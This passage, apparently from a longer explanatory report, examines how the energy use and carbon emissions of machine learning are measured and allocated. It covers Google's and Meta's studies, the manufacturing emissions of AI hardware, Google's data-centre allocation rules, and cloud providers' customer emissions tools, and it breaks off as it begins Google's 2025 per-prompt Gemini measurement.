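Part of Oklahoma's advantage comes from contracts for clean power. Du and colleagues call the site's 0.088 tonnes per megawatt-hour a net figure, which in Google's usage included credit for clean power bought locally. Patterson and colleagues list the resulting emissions as "gross" because the total excludes only the broader credits for matching a year's consumption with clean power purchases that may be made elsewhere. GPT-3's emissions figure instead uses the unadjusted US average.

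The forecast that total emissions from training will level off and then fall before 2030 depends on everyone in machine learning adopting the four practices. It covers only the operational emissions of training. It excludes serving, which used more of Google's energy, and manufacturing, which Patterson and colleagues thought was probably the bigger climate problem in information technology.

They had some evidence that efficiency could keep up with demand. Besides machine learning's steady share of Google's energy use, they cited an estimate that the world's data centres used only 6% more energy in 2018 than in 2010, although computing capacity had grown by 550%. This was largely because work had moved from small server rooms to the cloud. Only 15 to 20% of work had moved by 2021, so they expected more savings.

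A company can move to an efficient data centre or a clean grid only once. Google's PUE was already about 1.1, and the minimum is 1. Further savings have to come from models and chips. In the Transformer example, these cut energy use by a factor of 57 in four years, or about 2.75 a year. At that rate, total energy use falls only if companies increase the amount of training by a factor of less than 2.75 a year.

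Google's record did not show a plateau. The company was already following all four practices, and its figures suggest that machine learning's energy use probably grew along with the company's. Google's language model GLaM shows how this happens. Du and colleagues report that it needed only 213 MWh to match GPT-3, a sixth of GPT-3's energy. To get a better model, Google trained it on more than twice as much text, which took 456 MWh in all. Patterson and colleagues suggest that machine learning's share also stayed steady because every project has a budget. But a company can raise its budgets, and Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) reports that Google's electricity demand in 2025 was roughly 3.5 times its 2019 level.

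Reviewers of the 2021 paper also objected to the fourth practice, suspecting that training a model at a clean site would just push other work to dirtier ones. Patterson and colleagues answered that data centres have idle capacity much of the time, that cloud companies buy more land than they need at first, and that demand for clean power funds new wind and solar farms. They also argued that training can run wherever the power is cleanest, whereas serving has to be spread around the world to give users quick answers. Their reply is convincing for a few large training runs in 2021, but less so when a company adds machines faster than its grids can add clean power.

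### No newer percentage

Google does not appear to have published an updated percentage since 2022. Jeff Dean, its chief scientist and one of the paper's authors, came closest in July 2024, when he told a conference that AI's share of data-centre usage was "a very small portion right now but growing fast", according to Fortune (2024), but he gave no number. If he meant Google's own data centres, "very small" is an odd description of 10 to 15%, so he may have meant the whole industry, or only newer systems such as chatbots.

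Google's more recent publications give company-wide totals, with no separate figure for machine learning. *AI's Potential for the Planet (and Beyond)* (Vahdat, Gomes and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Google executives about AI's environmental costs and benefits, reports that the company's data centres used 27% more electricity in 2024 than in 2023, for all products "including AI". *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* (Brandt, 2026) gives a rise of 37% for 2025 and links it to growing demand for AI. Applying the earlier percentages to the 42 TWh that Google's data centres used in 2025 would give 4 to 6 TWh for machine learning. The real amount was probably higher, because AI seems to have driven much of the growth.

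## 2022: Meta divides the footprint by stage and adds the hardware

Google's researchers measured how much of the company's energy went to machine learning, but they left out the emissions from making the hardware. In the same year, Wu, Raghavendra and colleagues (2022), in *Sustainable AI*, divided the footprint of Meta's machine learning by stage and included the emissions from manufacturing its hardware. They report that Meta's data centres used 7.17 TWh in 2020 but not what share went to machine learning, so readers can't calculate a total for Meta's machine learning from the paper.

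### Two ways to divide the work

Meta devoted about 10% of its AI machines' power capacity to experiments, 20% to training and 70% to serving. Power capacity is the electricity supply a company reserves for its machines, which seldom draw all of it.

Wu and colleagues also break down the energy used for one model, RM1, which recommends and ranks content for Meta's users. About 31% went to storing and preparing data, 29% to experiments and training together, and 40% to serving.

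| | Meta, all AI machines | Meta, RM1 only | Google, all machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Power capacity | Energy | Energy |
| Data | Not listed | 31% | Mostly left out |
| Experiments and training | 10% + 20% | 29% | Two fifths |
| Serving | 70% | 40% | Three fifths |

Much of the gap between the 70% and 40% figures for serving comes from the data stage. Without that stage, RM1's energy splits 42:58 between development and serving. The rest of the gap could come from the difference between power capacity and energy used. A company has to reserve enough power to serve users at the busiest hour, and much of it goes unused at night. For example, a company might reserve 30 megawatts for experiments and training and 70 for serving. If the machines draw an average of 80% of the first amount and 50% of the second, they use 24 and 35 megawatts, a split of 41:59.

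Neither result confirms Google's two fifths and three fifths, though both are similar. The 80% and the half are invented, and RM1 is one model, whereas Google counted every model on its machines. Capacity can also misrepresent where work runs, because at quiet times Meta makes up to 25% of its web servers available for other jobs, including training, and a list of AI machines would probably not include those servers.

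Most estimates pay too little attention to the data stage. The training data for two of Meta's recommendation tasks grew 2.4 and 1.9 times in two years, and the bandwidth needed to read it grew 3.2 times. For some large tasks, reading the data took more power than training. A count that left out storage and data preparation, as Google's mostly did, would have missed nearly a third of RM1's energy. Data's share of energy is probably smaller for language models, which don't need a constant supply of users' latest clicks.

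### Six models and their retraining

Wu and colleagues calculated the operational emissions of six models that accounted for the vast majority of Meta's serving computation. Five (RM1 to RM5) recommend and rank content, and the sixth (LM) translates text. They measured the energy, assumed a PUE of 1.1 and used the carbon intensity of the local grids.

For the recommendation models, training and serving caused roughly equal emissions. For the translation model, training caused 35% and serving 65%. Training here includes experiments and "online training", in which a recommendation model keeps adjusting to recent data after its release.

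Training each model emitted about 173 tonnes on average, 1.8 times as much as training Google's chatbot Meena and a third as much as training GPT-3. In one passage, the researchers seem to apply this average to the models' whole life cycle. But in their 2024 follow-up, Wu and colleagues give 45.2 tonnes for training the translation model and over four times as much for the average recommendation model. Those figures are consistent with an average for training alone.

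These figures can't be scaled up to a year because the researchers counted serving and online training only over the period of the initial, offline training, and they don't say how long that was. Adding serving at the reported ratios gives about 2,100 tonnes for all six models. At 0.429 tonnes per megawatt-hour, that is about 5,000 MWh, less than 0.1% of the electricity that Meta's data centres used in 2020. Nearly all of Meta's serving would use far more than that in a year, so the period was probably days or weeks.

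Most individual runs at Meta were far smaller than GPT-3's training run, which took about 148,000 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one GPU working for a day). Half of the experiments on Meta's research cluster took no more than 1.5 GPU-days and 99% took no more than 24, although a few models with a trillion parameters took over 500. For models in use, the median training run took 2.96 GPU-days, and 99% took no more than 125.

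The small runs add up because Meta repeated them often. It retrained the models behind its search service every hour and its translation models every week. Retraining a model of median size every hour for a year takes about 26,000 GPU-days, so six such models would use as much GPU time each year as training GPT-3 once.

### Spreading a machine's manufacture over its work

To assign a machine's embodied emissions to particular jobs, Wu and colleagues use a simple formula, which they add up over all the machines involved:

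embodied emissions = (time used ÷ lifetime) × emissions from making the machine

Meta assumes that servers last three to five years and are busy 30 to 60% of the time. The formula doesn't show how the busy time is used, but presumably Meta divides all the manufacturing emissions among the busy hours.

Hardly any studies of GPU manufacture existed, so they estimated those manufacturing emissions from a weak substitute, the published footprint of Apple's 2019 Mac Pro, a desktop computer with a 28-core processor and two AMD graphics chips. The preprint by Wu, Raghavendra and colleagues (2021), posted the previous October, gives this footprint as 2,000 kilograms of CO2. They assumed half as much for servers without GPUs.

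A machine that lasts four years, or 35,040 hours, and is busy half the time works for 17,520 hours. If making the machine emits 2,000 kg, a job that needs 10,000 machine-hours has embodied emissions of 10,000 ÷ 17,520 × 2,000 kg, or about 1,140 kg. If each machine draws 500 watts, the job's electricity emits about 2,360 kg at a PUE of 1.1 and 429 grams per kilowatt-hour. Manufacturing then accounts for about a third of the total. At the extremes of Meta's assumptions, the same job's embodied emissions would be 760 kg or 2,540 kg.

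Meta found a similar split for its large models. Manufacturing emissions were about half of location-based operational emissions, which the researchers round to 30:70. The split depends heavily on the kind of machine. If the example used an eight-GPU server drawing 8 kW, with the same 2,000 kg of manufacturing emissions, manufacturing would be only 3% of the total.

Busy machines also spread their manufacturing emissions over more work. In the preprint, Wu and colleagues calculate that raising GPU utilisation from 20% to about 80% would cut the translation model's total footprint to a third. Most of Meta's experiments ran at only 30 to 50% GPU utilisation.

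### Better figures for accelerators

In 2025, Google researchers published *An Introduction to Life-Cycle Emissions of Artificial Intelligence Hardware*, a study of five TPUs from raw material extraction to disposal. David Patterson, one of the researchers, wrote on the blog of SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects, that it was probably the first paper to report the carbon footprint of making AI accelerators. More than 100 companies supply parts for Google's AI servers, which helps explain why outsiders had relied on substitutes.

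Nvidia's *HGX H100 PCF Summary* gives 1,312 kg for a board with eight H100 GPUs, or 164 kg per GPU, up to when the board leaves the factory. Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2026), in *The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production*, estimated 225 kg per GPU from the area of the processor, the amount of memory and a fixed allowance for other parts. The estimates differ most on memory, for which they have 176 kg and Nvidia has 68 kg. They suggest that the two studies used different databases. They also assume that memory chips are still as dense as in 2015 to 2021, which probably makes their figure too high for newer cards.

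Estimates for whole computing centres are much higher per GPU because they include more equipment. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) puts a server with four H100s in the French supercomputer Jean Zay at 2,056 kg, including 656 kg for the GPUs. The server's total happens to be almost the same as Meta's figure for the Mac Pro. *Green500* (2026) gives 387.2 tonnes for Kuma, a cluster that, judging from its figures, has 320 H100s.

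| What the estimate covers | Emissions per H100 |
|---|---|
| GPU and its share of the board (Nvidia) | 164 kg |
| GPU card (Morand and colleagues) | 225 kg |
| Jean Zay: GPU and a quarter of its server | 514 kg |
| Kuma: also network, storage, administration servers and spare parts | 1,210 kg |

The assumed lifetime widens the gap. Kuma's operators plan to use it for six years, and spreading the hardware's footprint over every hour of that period gives 23 grams per GPU-hour. The Jean Zay study assumes ten years for its servers, which gives about 6 grams. If these machines were idle half the time, the figures per working hour would double. The invented company from the first section, with 8.76 million accelerator-hours a year, would have to add about 50 tonnes using the Jean Zay figure or 200 using Kuma's, compared with the 315 calculated from Google's 90:10 split.

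No accounting rule settles which of these is right. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026) notes that companies have no standard convention for spreading manufacturing emissions over the life of hardware or models, and that they have business reasons to keep their replacement schedules secret. Estimates of the manufacturing emissions themselves also differ. *Measured from the feed* (2026), a study of AI video generation, found that one public tool gives roughly twice the figure in another dataset for the same GPUs.

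Making newer chips produces more emissions. The database Climatiq lists 2,274 kg for Nvidia's eight-GPU B200 board, 73% more than for its predecessor, the H100 board. According to Nvidia's *HGX B200 PCF Summary*, memory accounts for 49% of the total. But the new board is 2.3 times faster at 16-bit arithmetic, so Nvidia reports that embodied emissions fell from 0.66 to 0.50 grams per exaflop, a billion billion floating-point operations. Dividing 2,274 kg by 0.50 grams per exaflop gives the number of operations that Nvidia assumed over the board's life. That number equals four years of nonstop work at peak speed, which no real machine achieves.

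Sales have grown much faster than emissions per chip. Morand and colleagues cite estimates that Nvidia sold around 200,000 AI cards in the first quarter of 2022 and more than a million in the last quarter of 2024. They estimate that making the cards sold in the year to September 2024 emitted 698,000 tonnes, with a range from 430,000 to 1,074,000. The 698,000 figure is about the same as the low estimate of emissions from running all of Google's machine learning in 2020.

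### How clean-energy purchases change the hardware's share

Hardware's share of the footprint rises when clean-energy purchases lower operational emissions, as in Google's TPU assessment. In *Sustainable AI*, manufacturing became the largest source of emissions once Wu and colleagues credited Meta for its solar and other carbon-free energy.

Better data on Google's most recent chip show the same effect. Huang and Patterson (2026), in *AI infrastructure efficiency*, report emissions for Ironwood, Google's seventh-generation TPU, per exaflop of work the chips performed in January 2026. They give the location-based operational figure and the embodied share under both methods, and the other amounts can be calculated from these.

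| Ironwood, grams of CO2e per exaflop | Location-based | Market-based |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | 195 | about 57 |
| Manufacture, transport and buildings | about 17 | about 17 |
| Embodied share | 8% | 23% |

The 17 grams are more than 30 times Nvidia's 0.50 because Google counts only the operations its chips actually performed, and includes the host server and the data-centre building. Google still leaves out racks, network equipment and separate storage. Huang and Patterson say their results are not a complete count of the company's AI emissions.

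An independent study of another chip, Nvidia's A100, also found that electricity causes most of the climate impact. *More than Carbon* (Falk, Ekchajzer and colleagues, 2025) calculated that use caused 96% of the climate impact of training GPT-4. But use was the main cause in only 10 of the 16 kinds of environmental damage the study examined. Metal depletion, for example, comes almost entirely from manufacture, according to Morand and colleagues.

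Meta's 30% is well above the location-based shares in these later studies. This may be because Meta's machines in 2021 drew far less power than today's accelerators, so electricity added less to the total. The Mac Pro figure is a less likely reason, since it was close to the figure for a modern four-GPU server.

Company reports suggest even higher shares. In their follow-up, Wu and colleagues calculate from these reports that hardware and construction caused 67.9% of data-centre emissions at Meta in 2022, 47.4% at Google, 40.1% at Microsoft and 51.7% at Oracle. On the SIGARCH blog, Patterson explains why an earlier analysis of company reports also disagreed with Google's life-cycle study. Companies usually report all the emissions from making a server in the year they buy it, whereas a life-cycle study spreads them over the years of use. If making a batch of servers emits 600 tonnes and the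 servers last six years, the company reports 600 tonnes in the first year, while the study assigns 100 tonnes to each year. A company that buys more servers every year will therefore report a high embodied share.

Patterson adds that company reports include office buildings, consumer devices and ordinary servers, and that many companies lower their operational figures with certificates bought separately from the power. His explanation of the high percentages is convincing, though as a Google engineer he has an interest in the comparison. For a fleet total, the yearly figure measures the emissions caused by a company's purchases that year, while the spread-out figure measures how much manufacturing its current work depends on.

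Operation might still cause a substantial share of emissions even with much cleaner electricity. Google's researchers considered a future in which 90% of the energy for data centres is carbon-free, and another in which the same is true for factories as well. In these scenarios, operation would still cause about 40 to 50% of emissions.

### Efficiency rises and so does electricity use

Wu and colleagues report that Meta's engineers cut the power needed for its AI work by an average of 20% every six months, through more efficient models, better software, better-run data centres and new hardware. Their most extreme example is the translation model, which became about 810 times as efficient. Storing frequently used results instead of recomputing them improved its efficiency by a factor of 6.7, moving it from CPUs to GPUs by another factor of 10.1, and using less precise arithmetic and custom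 GPU code by a further factor of 12.

Meta's training capacity grew 2.9 times in 18 months and its serving capacity 2.5 times. The researchers report a net 28.5% reduction in operational power over two years (25.8% in their takeaways), but also say AI's total electricity demand kept rising. These statements can both be true if the reduction is relative to what Meta would have used without the improvements. Their chart supports this reading because it compares an optimised case with a baseline.

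They interpret the growth as an example of Jevons paradox, named after the economist who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal. In this view, more efficient computing encourages Meta to find new uses for AI, which consume the energy saved. That is plausible for services like translation, which Meta could hardly have offered so widely at 810 times the energy. But the figures show only that efficiency and demand grew together. Meta's recommendation models became 20 times larger between 2019 and 2021, and competition for users might have driven much of that growth anyway. The researchers couldn't measure how much extra demand the savings caused because they had no comparable company without the improvements.

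Patterson and his colleagues at Google were more hopeful about efficiency in the same year, because machine learning's share of the company's energy had held steady. Google's newer figures look more like Meta's, with electricity use rising despite gains in efficiency. Huang and Patterson report that Ironwood emits 3.7 times less carbon per operation than the TPU v5p, and that the older TPU v5e improved by 43% in 15 months, mainly because Google used it more fully.

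## Dividing shared data centres among their users: Google's method of 2024

Google and Meta both published figures in 2022 that depended on dividing the energy of shared machines, but neither set out its rules in full. Google did so in *Carbon accounting in the Cloud* (Schneider and Mattia, 2024), written by two of its data scientists. The paper describes how Google assigns its data centres' electricity, hour by hour, to the teams and products that use it. Google began collecting the detailed records for this in 2020, because it wanted to find savings and needed figures for the businesses that rent its computers and have to report their own emissions.

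### Why a power meter is not enough

A meter shows how much electricity a server draws, but not how much of it each user is responsible for. Google's data centres hold millions of devices of hundreds of types, and one server may handle email for one team while analysing sales data for another.

Teams with high-priority jobs, which Google calls production jobs, also often reserve more processors and memory than they normally need, in case demand suddenly rises. Lower-priority jobs run on the spare capacity and must give it up when the production jobs need it.

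A server's power also does not rise in proportion to its work. An idle server draws about 45% of its peak power. A server with a peak of 400 watts might draw 270 watts running one job and 355 running two identical jobs. If a company assigned each job the power it added, the first would get 270 watts, including the idle power, and the second about 85, although they do the same work.

Finally, teams at Google use one another's software. Gmail, for example, stores its messages in Colossus, a storage system that another team runs for the whole company. Dividing energy and carbon by readings from the storage machines would attribute Gmail's storage to Colossus and make Gmail's footprint look too small.

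### Separating idle power from dynamic power

Google samples each machine's power every five minutes and averages the readings over the hour. It also has a recorded idle power for each machine. Schneider and Mattia split the hourly average into two parts:

idle power = the smaller of the recorded idle power and the measured power

dynamic power = measured power − idle power

Taking the smaller number prevents negative dynamic power when the recorded idle power is too high. If the record gives an idle power of 210 watts but the machine draws only 200, all 200 watts count as idle power and the dynamic power is zero instead of minus 10.

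Some machines have a single owner, and that team bears all their idle power. For shared machines, Google adds up the idle power of a whole cluster, a group of machines that are usually in one building, and divides it according to what each team has reserved there. It converts the different resources into a common unit by the power they draw when busy. One core of an Intel Skylake processor counts the same as 20 GiB of memory, 1 TiB of solid-state storage or 6 TiB of hard disk. (A GiB is slightly more than a gigabyte and a TiB slightly more than a terabyte.)

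For example, one team might reserve 100 cores and 400 GiB of memory, which makes 120 units, and another might reserve 20 cores and 360 TiB of hard disk, which makes 80. The first team is then assigned 60% of the shared idle power and the second 40%, regardless of how much either uses. Schneider and Mattia concede that weights based on idle power might be more accurate, but Google already had the busy-power figures and keeps them up to date for other purposes.

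Google divides each machine's dynamic power for each hour among teams in proportion to the processor time they actually used, adjusted for the speed of the processor. This probably assigns too little power to teams whose programs need a lot of memory, because memory draws power too. Schneider and Mattia accept this error to keep the rule simple.

The idle rule affects how a lot of energy is divided among users. Google's paper cites an older study in which idle power made up about 60% of a server's average consumption. The paper also charts a Google cluster for a week in September 2023, when idle power was slightly more than half.

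### A cluster with two users

Schneider and Mattia illustrate the rules with an invented cluster that has two users. One runs production jobs and has reserved all the machines, while the other runs low-priority jobs on capacity the first leaves unused. The machines are 80% busy by day, when they draw 14 MW, and 60% busy at night, when they draw 12 MW. Idle power is 6 MW at both times. The production user does 75% of the daytime work and 50% of the night-time work.

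By day, the production user bears all 6 MW of idle power and three quarters of the 8 MW of dynamic power, or 12 MW in total. The other user bears the remaining 2 MW. At night, dynamic power falls to 6 MW and the two users split it equally, so the production user bears 6 + 3 = 9 MW and the other user bears 3 MW.

The result is very different if each user simply bears a share of the total power that matches its share of the work. With 12 hours of day and 12 of night, the two rules give these figures:

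| | Production user, day / night | Other user, day / night | Production user, 24 hours | Other user, 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle power by reservation (Google) | 12 / 9 MW | 2 / 3 MW | 252 MWh | 60 MWh |
| All power by use | 10.5 / 6 MW | 3.5 / 6 MW | 198 MWh | 114 MWh |

The total is 312 MWh under either method, but dividing all of it in proportion to use nearly doubles the low-priority user's footprint. At night the two users do equal amounts of work, but Google's rule assigns one three times as much power as the other.

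A good argument for this is that the low-priority user is assigned only the power it adds. If that user left, the machines would be 60% busy by day and 30% at night. At the example's rate of 1 MW for every 10% of use, they would draw 12 MW by day and 9 MW at night, exactly what the production user is already assigned. Schneider and Mattia reason similarly that companies install machines because teams want capacity to be available, so the teams that reserve it should be assigned the power that the machines draw just by being switched on.

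The argument weakens if Google comes to rely on the low-priority work. It might then buy machines partly to run that work, but the rule would still assign the work none of their idle power. Schneider and Mattia describe their method as accounting, not as an estimate of cause and effect. When a team cancels a reservation, its footprint falls at once, but the idle machines keep drawing power until Google switches them off or gives them other work.

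### Services that use other services

After assigning every machine's power to a user, Google reassigns the energy of internal services such as Colossus to the teams that rely on them. For a few of the largest services, it has detailed records of each team's use. When a team reserves space in Bigtable, one of Google's databases, Google uses these records to convert the reservation into processors, memory and disk, and assigns the idle power directly to that team. It assigns the dynamic power first to the Bigtable team and then to Bigtable's users, in proportion to the processor time each caused. For Colossus, Google uses a blend of processor, hard-disk and solid-state use, because storage does most of its work on disks.

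These records cover about two thirds of the energy of shared services. For the many smaller services that make up the other third, Google instead divides the energy in proportion to what its teams pay one another for services in the internal accounts. In Schneider and Mattia's example, the advertising team pays $1,000 of the $10,000 that a storage service called Blobstore takes in one day, so it receives 10% of Blobstore's footprint.

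It receives that 10% at every site where Blobstore runs. A team that used the service only in Finland, where the electricity is clean, would still be assigned some of Blobstore's emissions in Singapore.

Services also form chains. For example, Google's Cloud Storage product runs on Blobstore, which stores its data in Colossus. Google handles these chains by running the calculation in rounds, one for the large services and two for the small ones. In a chain of three small services, some of the first one's energy would stay with the third instead of reaching the final product. This would assign energy to the wrong team but leave the company's total unchanged, and further rounds changed little in Google's tests.

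### Adding overheads and carbon

The figures so far cover only the computing equipment. Google multiplies each team's energy in each cluster by that cluster's PUE for the hour, which adds cooling and power losses to idle and dynamic power at the same rate. It then multiplies the result by the grid's carbon intensity for that hour.

The hourly carbon intensities come from Electricity Maps, a company that tracks about 200 grid zones and the power that flows between them. Denmark, for example, generates a good deal of electricity from coal, but in many hours it imports hydro and wind power from Norway and Sweden, which lowers the carbon intensity of the electricity Danish users consume. Where hourly data are missing, particularly in parts of Asia, Google uses annual national averages.

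Suppose the two-user cluster has a PUE of 1.1 and the grid emits 200 grams per kilowatt-hour by day and 500 at night. The production user's emissions for the 24 hours are 91 tonnes and the low-priority user's are 25. With a flat average of 350 grams, such as a yearly figure, they would be 97 and 23, because the average doesn't reflect that the low-priority user does more of its work at night.

These are location-based emissions. For Google's cloud business in 2023, the market-based figure was 63% lower on average.

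The method covers only the electricity that Google buys for its data centres (Scope 2). It leaves out power lost on the way from the power station, fuel extraction, coolant leaks, network equipment outside the data centres and small installations at internet providers. It also leaves out manufacturing, although Google adds an estimate of this to its customer reports.

### From products to paying customers

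In the last step, Google divides each cloud product's energy among the customers who bought it in proportion to list prices, ignoring discounts. Under the GHG Protocol's Scope 3 standard, companies should consider a physical measure first and may use an economic one where physical data are missing or too expensive to collect. Google uses prices because it had billing data for every product but no comparable physical data.

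If customers buy 10 units of one item at $28 and 15 units of another at $16, and the two items together use 30 watt-hours, allocating the energy in proportion to price assigns 1.62 watt-hours to each unit of the first item and 0.92 to each unit of the second. These amounts add up to the correct total, but they may have little to do with how much electricity each item uses. Schneider and Mattia point out that two items might use the same amount, and a customer who switched to one that was 20% cheaper would still see a 20% smaller footprint.

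Using prices to divide energy among customers could easily distort the figures for machine learning. If Google charges more for an accelerator because it is in short supply, the customers who rent it are also assigned more of the rental service's energy, even if the chip draws no more power than an older one. Schneider and Mattia suggest replacing prices with physical measures and testing the results against direct measurements of particular products.

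### What this means for machine learning

Nearly all of Google's machine-learning machines have a single owner, so their power doesn't need to be divided at the first step. The formula for shared idle power has no term for accelerators. The rule for dynamic power would work badly for accelerators because it is based on CPU use, and a job that keeps them busy may use little CPU time.

Idle power also matters less on these machines. The eight-GPU server that Newkirk and colleagues measured idled at 23% of the power it drew in training, while ordinary servers idle at 45% of their peak power.

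The owner of an accelerator is not always its final user. One owner, for example, is a group called ML Infrastructure, which presumably runs machines for other teams. Working out how much energy a product such as Maps uses for machine learning then depends on Google's records for shared services or on its internal charges. A company-wide total doesn't need this information, since it only requires adding up the energy used by all the machines.

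The energy used for storage and data preparation is harder to divide among teams. Under Google's conversion rates, a team that keeps 6,000 TiB of training data on hard disks is assigned as much shared idle power as one that reserves 1,000 processor cores. This improves on Google's 2022 count, which left out storage servers. But a central data team may prepare one set of text for ten models, and the energy it uses can be assigned to the teams that train them only if the accounts record who used the text.

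The energy use of machine-learning models is hardest to separate from that of other software when the models run on ordinary processors. Schneider and Mattia's method assigns energy to teams rather than to kinds of computing. A team that ranks search results may run a trained model and conventional software on the same server, and the method gives one figure for both. Google avoided this problem in its 2022 count by sampling software libraries, but did not settle how to treat idle power.

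In the earlier example of a server that draws 200 watts when idle and 300 on average, machine learning's share was 20 or 60 watts, depending on how idle power was treated. Under the 2024 rules, its share also depends on reservations. If the machine-learning service has reserved 30% of the cluster to be ready for busy hours, it is assigned 30% of the idle power, or 60 watts, plus its 20 watts of dynamic power, for a total of 80 watts.

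Google could probably use these records to update its 2022 percentage with much less effort than the original measurement took, but the paper gives no total for machine learning.

### Who should bear unused accelerators?

Companies keep spare accelerators to handle peak demand from users. The invented company from the first section has 500 accelerators for serving, which are busy half the time and average 0.6 kW each. Suppose its researchers start running experiments on them at night, keeping them busy for another quarter of the time. The accelerators then average 0.8 kW each and together use 4,555 MWh a year, including overheads.

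Google's rule still assigns 3,416 MWh to the serving team, as before, and assigns the extra 1,139 MWh to the experiments. Dividing all the energy by use would assign 3,037 MWh to serving and 1,518 MWh to the experiments. With five billion prompts a year, serving takes 0.68 watt-hours per prompt under Google's rule, 0.61 if all energy is divided by use, and 0.46 if the company leaves out idle power. Google's per-prompt study of 2025, which used the company's machine-level measurements, included the energy of idle machines.

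Charging the serving team seems right here, because the company bought the accelerators to answer users at busy times. It also gives researchers a reason to use chips that would otherwise stand idle, and discourages the serving team from reserving more than it needs. Industry guidance that Amazon follows, quoted in its *AWS Customer Carbon Footprint Methodology* (2025), also assigns equipment held as reserve capacity for a service to that service and its users.

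Some spare capacity has no obvious owner, however. A cloud company installs accelerators before it has customers for them, and it must attribute the power they draw while idle to someone. Since 2025, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has spread the emissions of unused capacity over all its customers in proportion to their use. If sites or server racks less than a year old are emptier than older ones of the same type, AWS also spreads the extra emissions over every service worldwide that uses that type of rack. Without this adjustment, the first customers at a new site half as full as usual would be assigned roughly double the emissions for the same work.

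That is fair to the early customers, but it makes the emissions of AI harder to add up. If some of the emissions from unused accelerators are assigned to customers who only store files, the figures for AI services will be too low, even though the company's total is complete. A fleet total for machine learning should include all the accelerators a company keeps switched on, regardless of which customers are assigned their emissions.

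### What the cloud companies show their customers

Google, Amazon and Microsoft estimate the emissions from customers' use of their cloud services and give customers the results, which now cover all three scopes. Google still uses the method that Schneider and Mattia describe, with additions. It offers market-based figures calculated from yearly data alongside its hourly location-based ones, according to Google Cloud's *Carbon Footprint reporting methodology*.

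Amazon starts with the electricity used by a whole site, taken from utility bills or estimates. It divides the emissions among racks of servers according to their *planned power draw*, the average power it expects each type of rack to need at busy times. It then divides each rack's emissions according to use, measured for example in hours of computing or gigabytes of storage. Where a service has no racks of its own, Amazon divides emissions according to revenue at standard prices.

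Planned power is a weaker basis than measured power when some machines use a larger share of their planned power than others. Suppose a site has AI racks with a planned draw of 600 kW and other racks with 400 kW. If the AI racks draw 90% of their planned power and the others draw 50%, AI uses 540 of the 740 kW, or 73%, but Amazon's rule assigns it 60% of the site's emissions.

Microsoft divides each region's emissions among customers according to their relative usage of its Azure cloud there. Its *Calculation methodology for Azure emissions* defines usage as a sum of computing, storage and data transfer.

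| | Google | Amazon | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main basis for dividing electricity | Hourly power readings, reservations and processor use | Planned power draw of racks, then use | Use in each region |
| Where money comes in | Smaller internal services, and list prices for customers | Services without their own racks | Billing data help to measure use |
| Assumed life of servers | 4 years | 6 years | 6 years |
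| Assumed life of buildings | 20 years | 50 years | Left out |

Microsoft's *What is Azure carbon optimization (Preview)* describes the company's use of billing data. The assumed lifetimes of equipment alone make the companies' manufacturing figures hard to compare. Google spreads manufacturing emissions over four years, while Amazon and Microsoft spread them over six. A server whose manufacture caused 2,400 kg of emissions therefore adds 600 kg a year to the emissions of Google's customers, but would add 400 kg at Amazon or Microsoft. Google says that its equipment lasts significantly longer than four years in practice, and that it chose the period to match its financial accounts.

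Google also divides manufacturing emissions among customers in proportion to their electricity use, whereas Amazon assigns them based on the racks each customer used. Accelerators use a lot of power relative to the emissions from making them, so Google's method probably assigns AI customers more than their share of manufacturing emissions.

None of the companies isolates AI completely. Llopis-Garcia (2026), in *Accounting for Purchased Artificial Intelligence Inference in Corporate Greenhouse Gas Inventories*, compared the tools as they stood in October 2026. Google lists Vertex AI, its platform for building and running models, and the Gemini API, through which other companies' software uses its Gemini models, as separate products. Microsoft's newer tool gives figures for individual resources, such as one virtual machine. Amazon shows three services (general computing, storage and content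 delivery) and groups everything else as "Other". Alexis Bateman, head of sustainability for Amazon's cloud business, told Trellis for *Amazon opens up its cloud emissions data* (2026) that customers couldn't yet separate AI, though the total included it. No company gives figures for individual models, so customers who want them have to make their own estimates.

Even the separate figures for AI services need care, because the companies keep correcting them. Google Cloud's *Carbon Footprint* release notes record changes to how it allocates shared machine-learning resources in August 2024 and February 2025. In September 2025, Google acknowledged that its customer data for AI services did not fully reflect the more complete method of its per-prompt study. In January 2026, it began to assign previously unallocated emissions from serving AI models, mostly to Vertex AI but also to at least nine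 other services, including speech recognition and image analysis. A customer's reported Vertex AI emissions may therefore have jumped that month even if its use of the service had not changed. Google also spreads the increase over everything it sells within those services, whether or not a particular item involves running a model.

Amazon had a similar problem. According to AWS's *Customer Carbon Footprint Tool Release Notes*, the company had wrongly treated the emissions of several services, including its machine-learning platform SageMaker, as general overhead instead of assigning them by use or revenue. It corrected this for data from March 2025. It also found that it had overestimated location-based emissions in Frankfurt by about 29% for more than a year. Third parties have reviewed both companies' methods, but no auditor has verified Google's customer figures.

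Customers can also run AI on services that the cloud company does not label as AI. If a start-up rented accelerators and trained its own model on them, the emissions would appear under Google's or Amazon's general computing service. The tools also cover only what customers buy, so the energy that Google uses to run models for Search or YouTube does not appear as AI in any customer's report.

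## 2025: measuring the energy of serving users

In August 2025, Google published a measurement of the energy its Gemini assistant uses. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025. Before this paper, outsiders had modelled the energy use of commercial services or metered open models on test machines, but the largest companies had published no measurements from the machines that serve their users.

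### Metering Gemini's machines

The researchers first listed every language model behind the assistant, including supporting models that classify prompts or rank answers. Google's records link each model to its computing jobs, and each job to the machines that run it. The researchers then read those machines' power draw from their power supplies, building on the method Schneider and Mattia had described. They measured for at least a day, counted the prompts each model handled in that time, and divided the energy by the number of prompts.

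They calculate the parts of the energy as follows, adding up the results for every machine and hour:

total = average machine power × time assigned to the model × PUE

overhead = average machine power × time assigned to the model × (PUE − 1)

idle = idle power × idle time

active = total − overhead − idle

The method then splits the active energy between the accelerators and the *host* in proportion to the power each draws. The host consists of the ordinary processors and memory that supply the accelerators with work.

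Suppose a machine draws 4 kW for 16 busy hours a day and 1 kW for 8 idle hours, an average of 3 kW. Accelerators account for 70% of its power and the host for 30%. It answers 327,000 prompts a day in a building with a PUE of 1.09, Google's average.

| Part | Calculation | Energy per day | Energy per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
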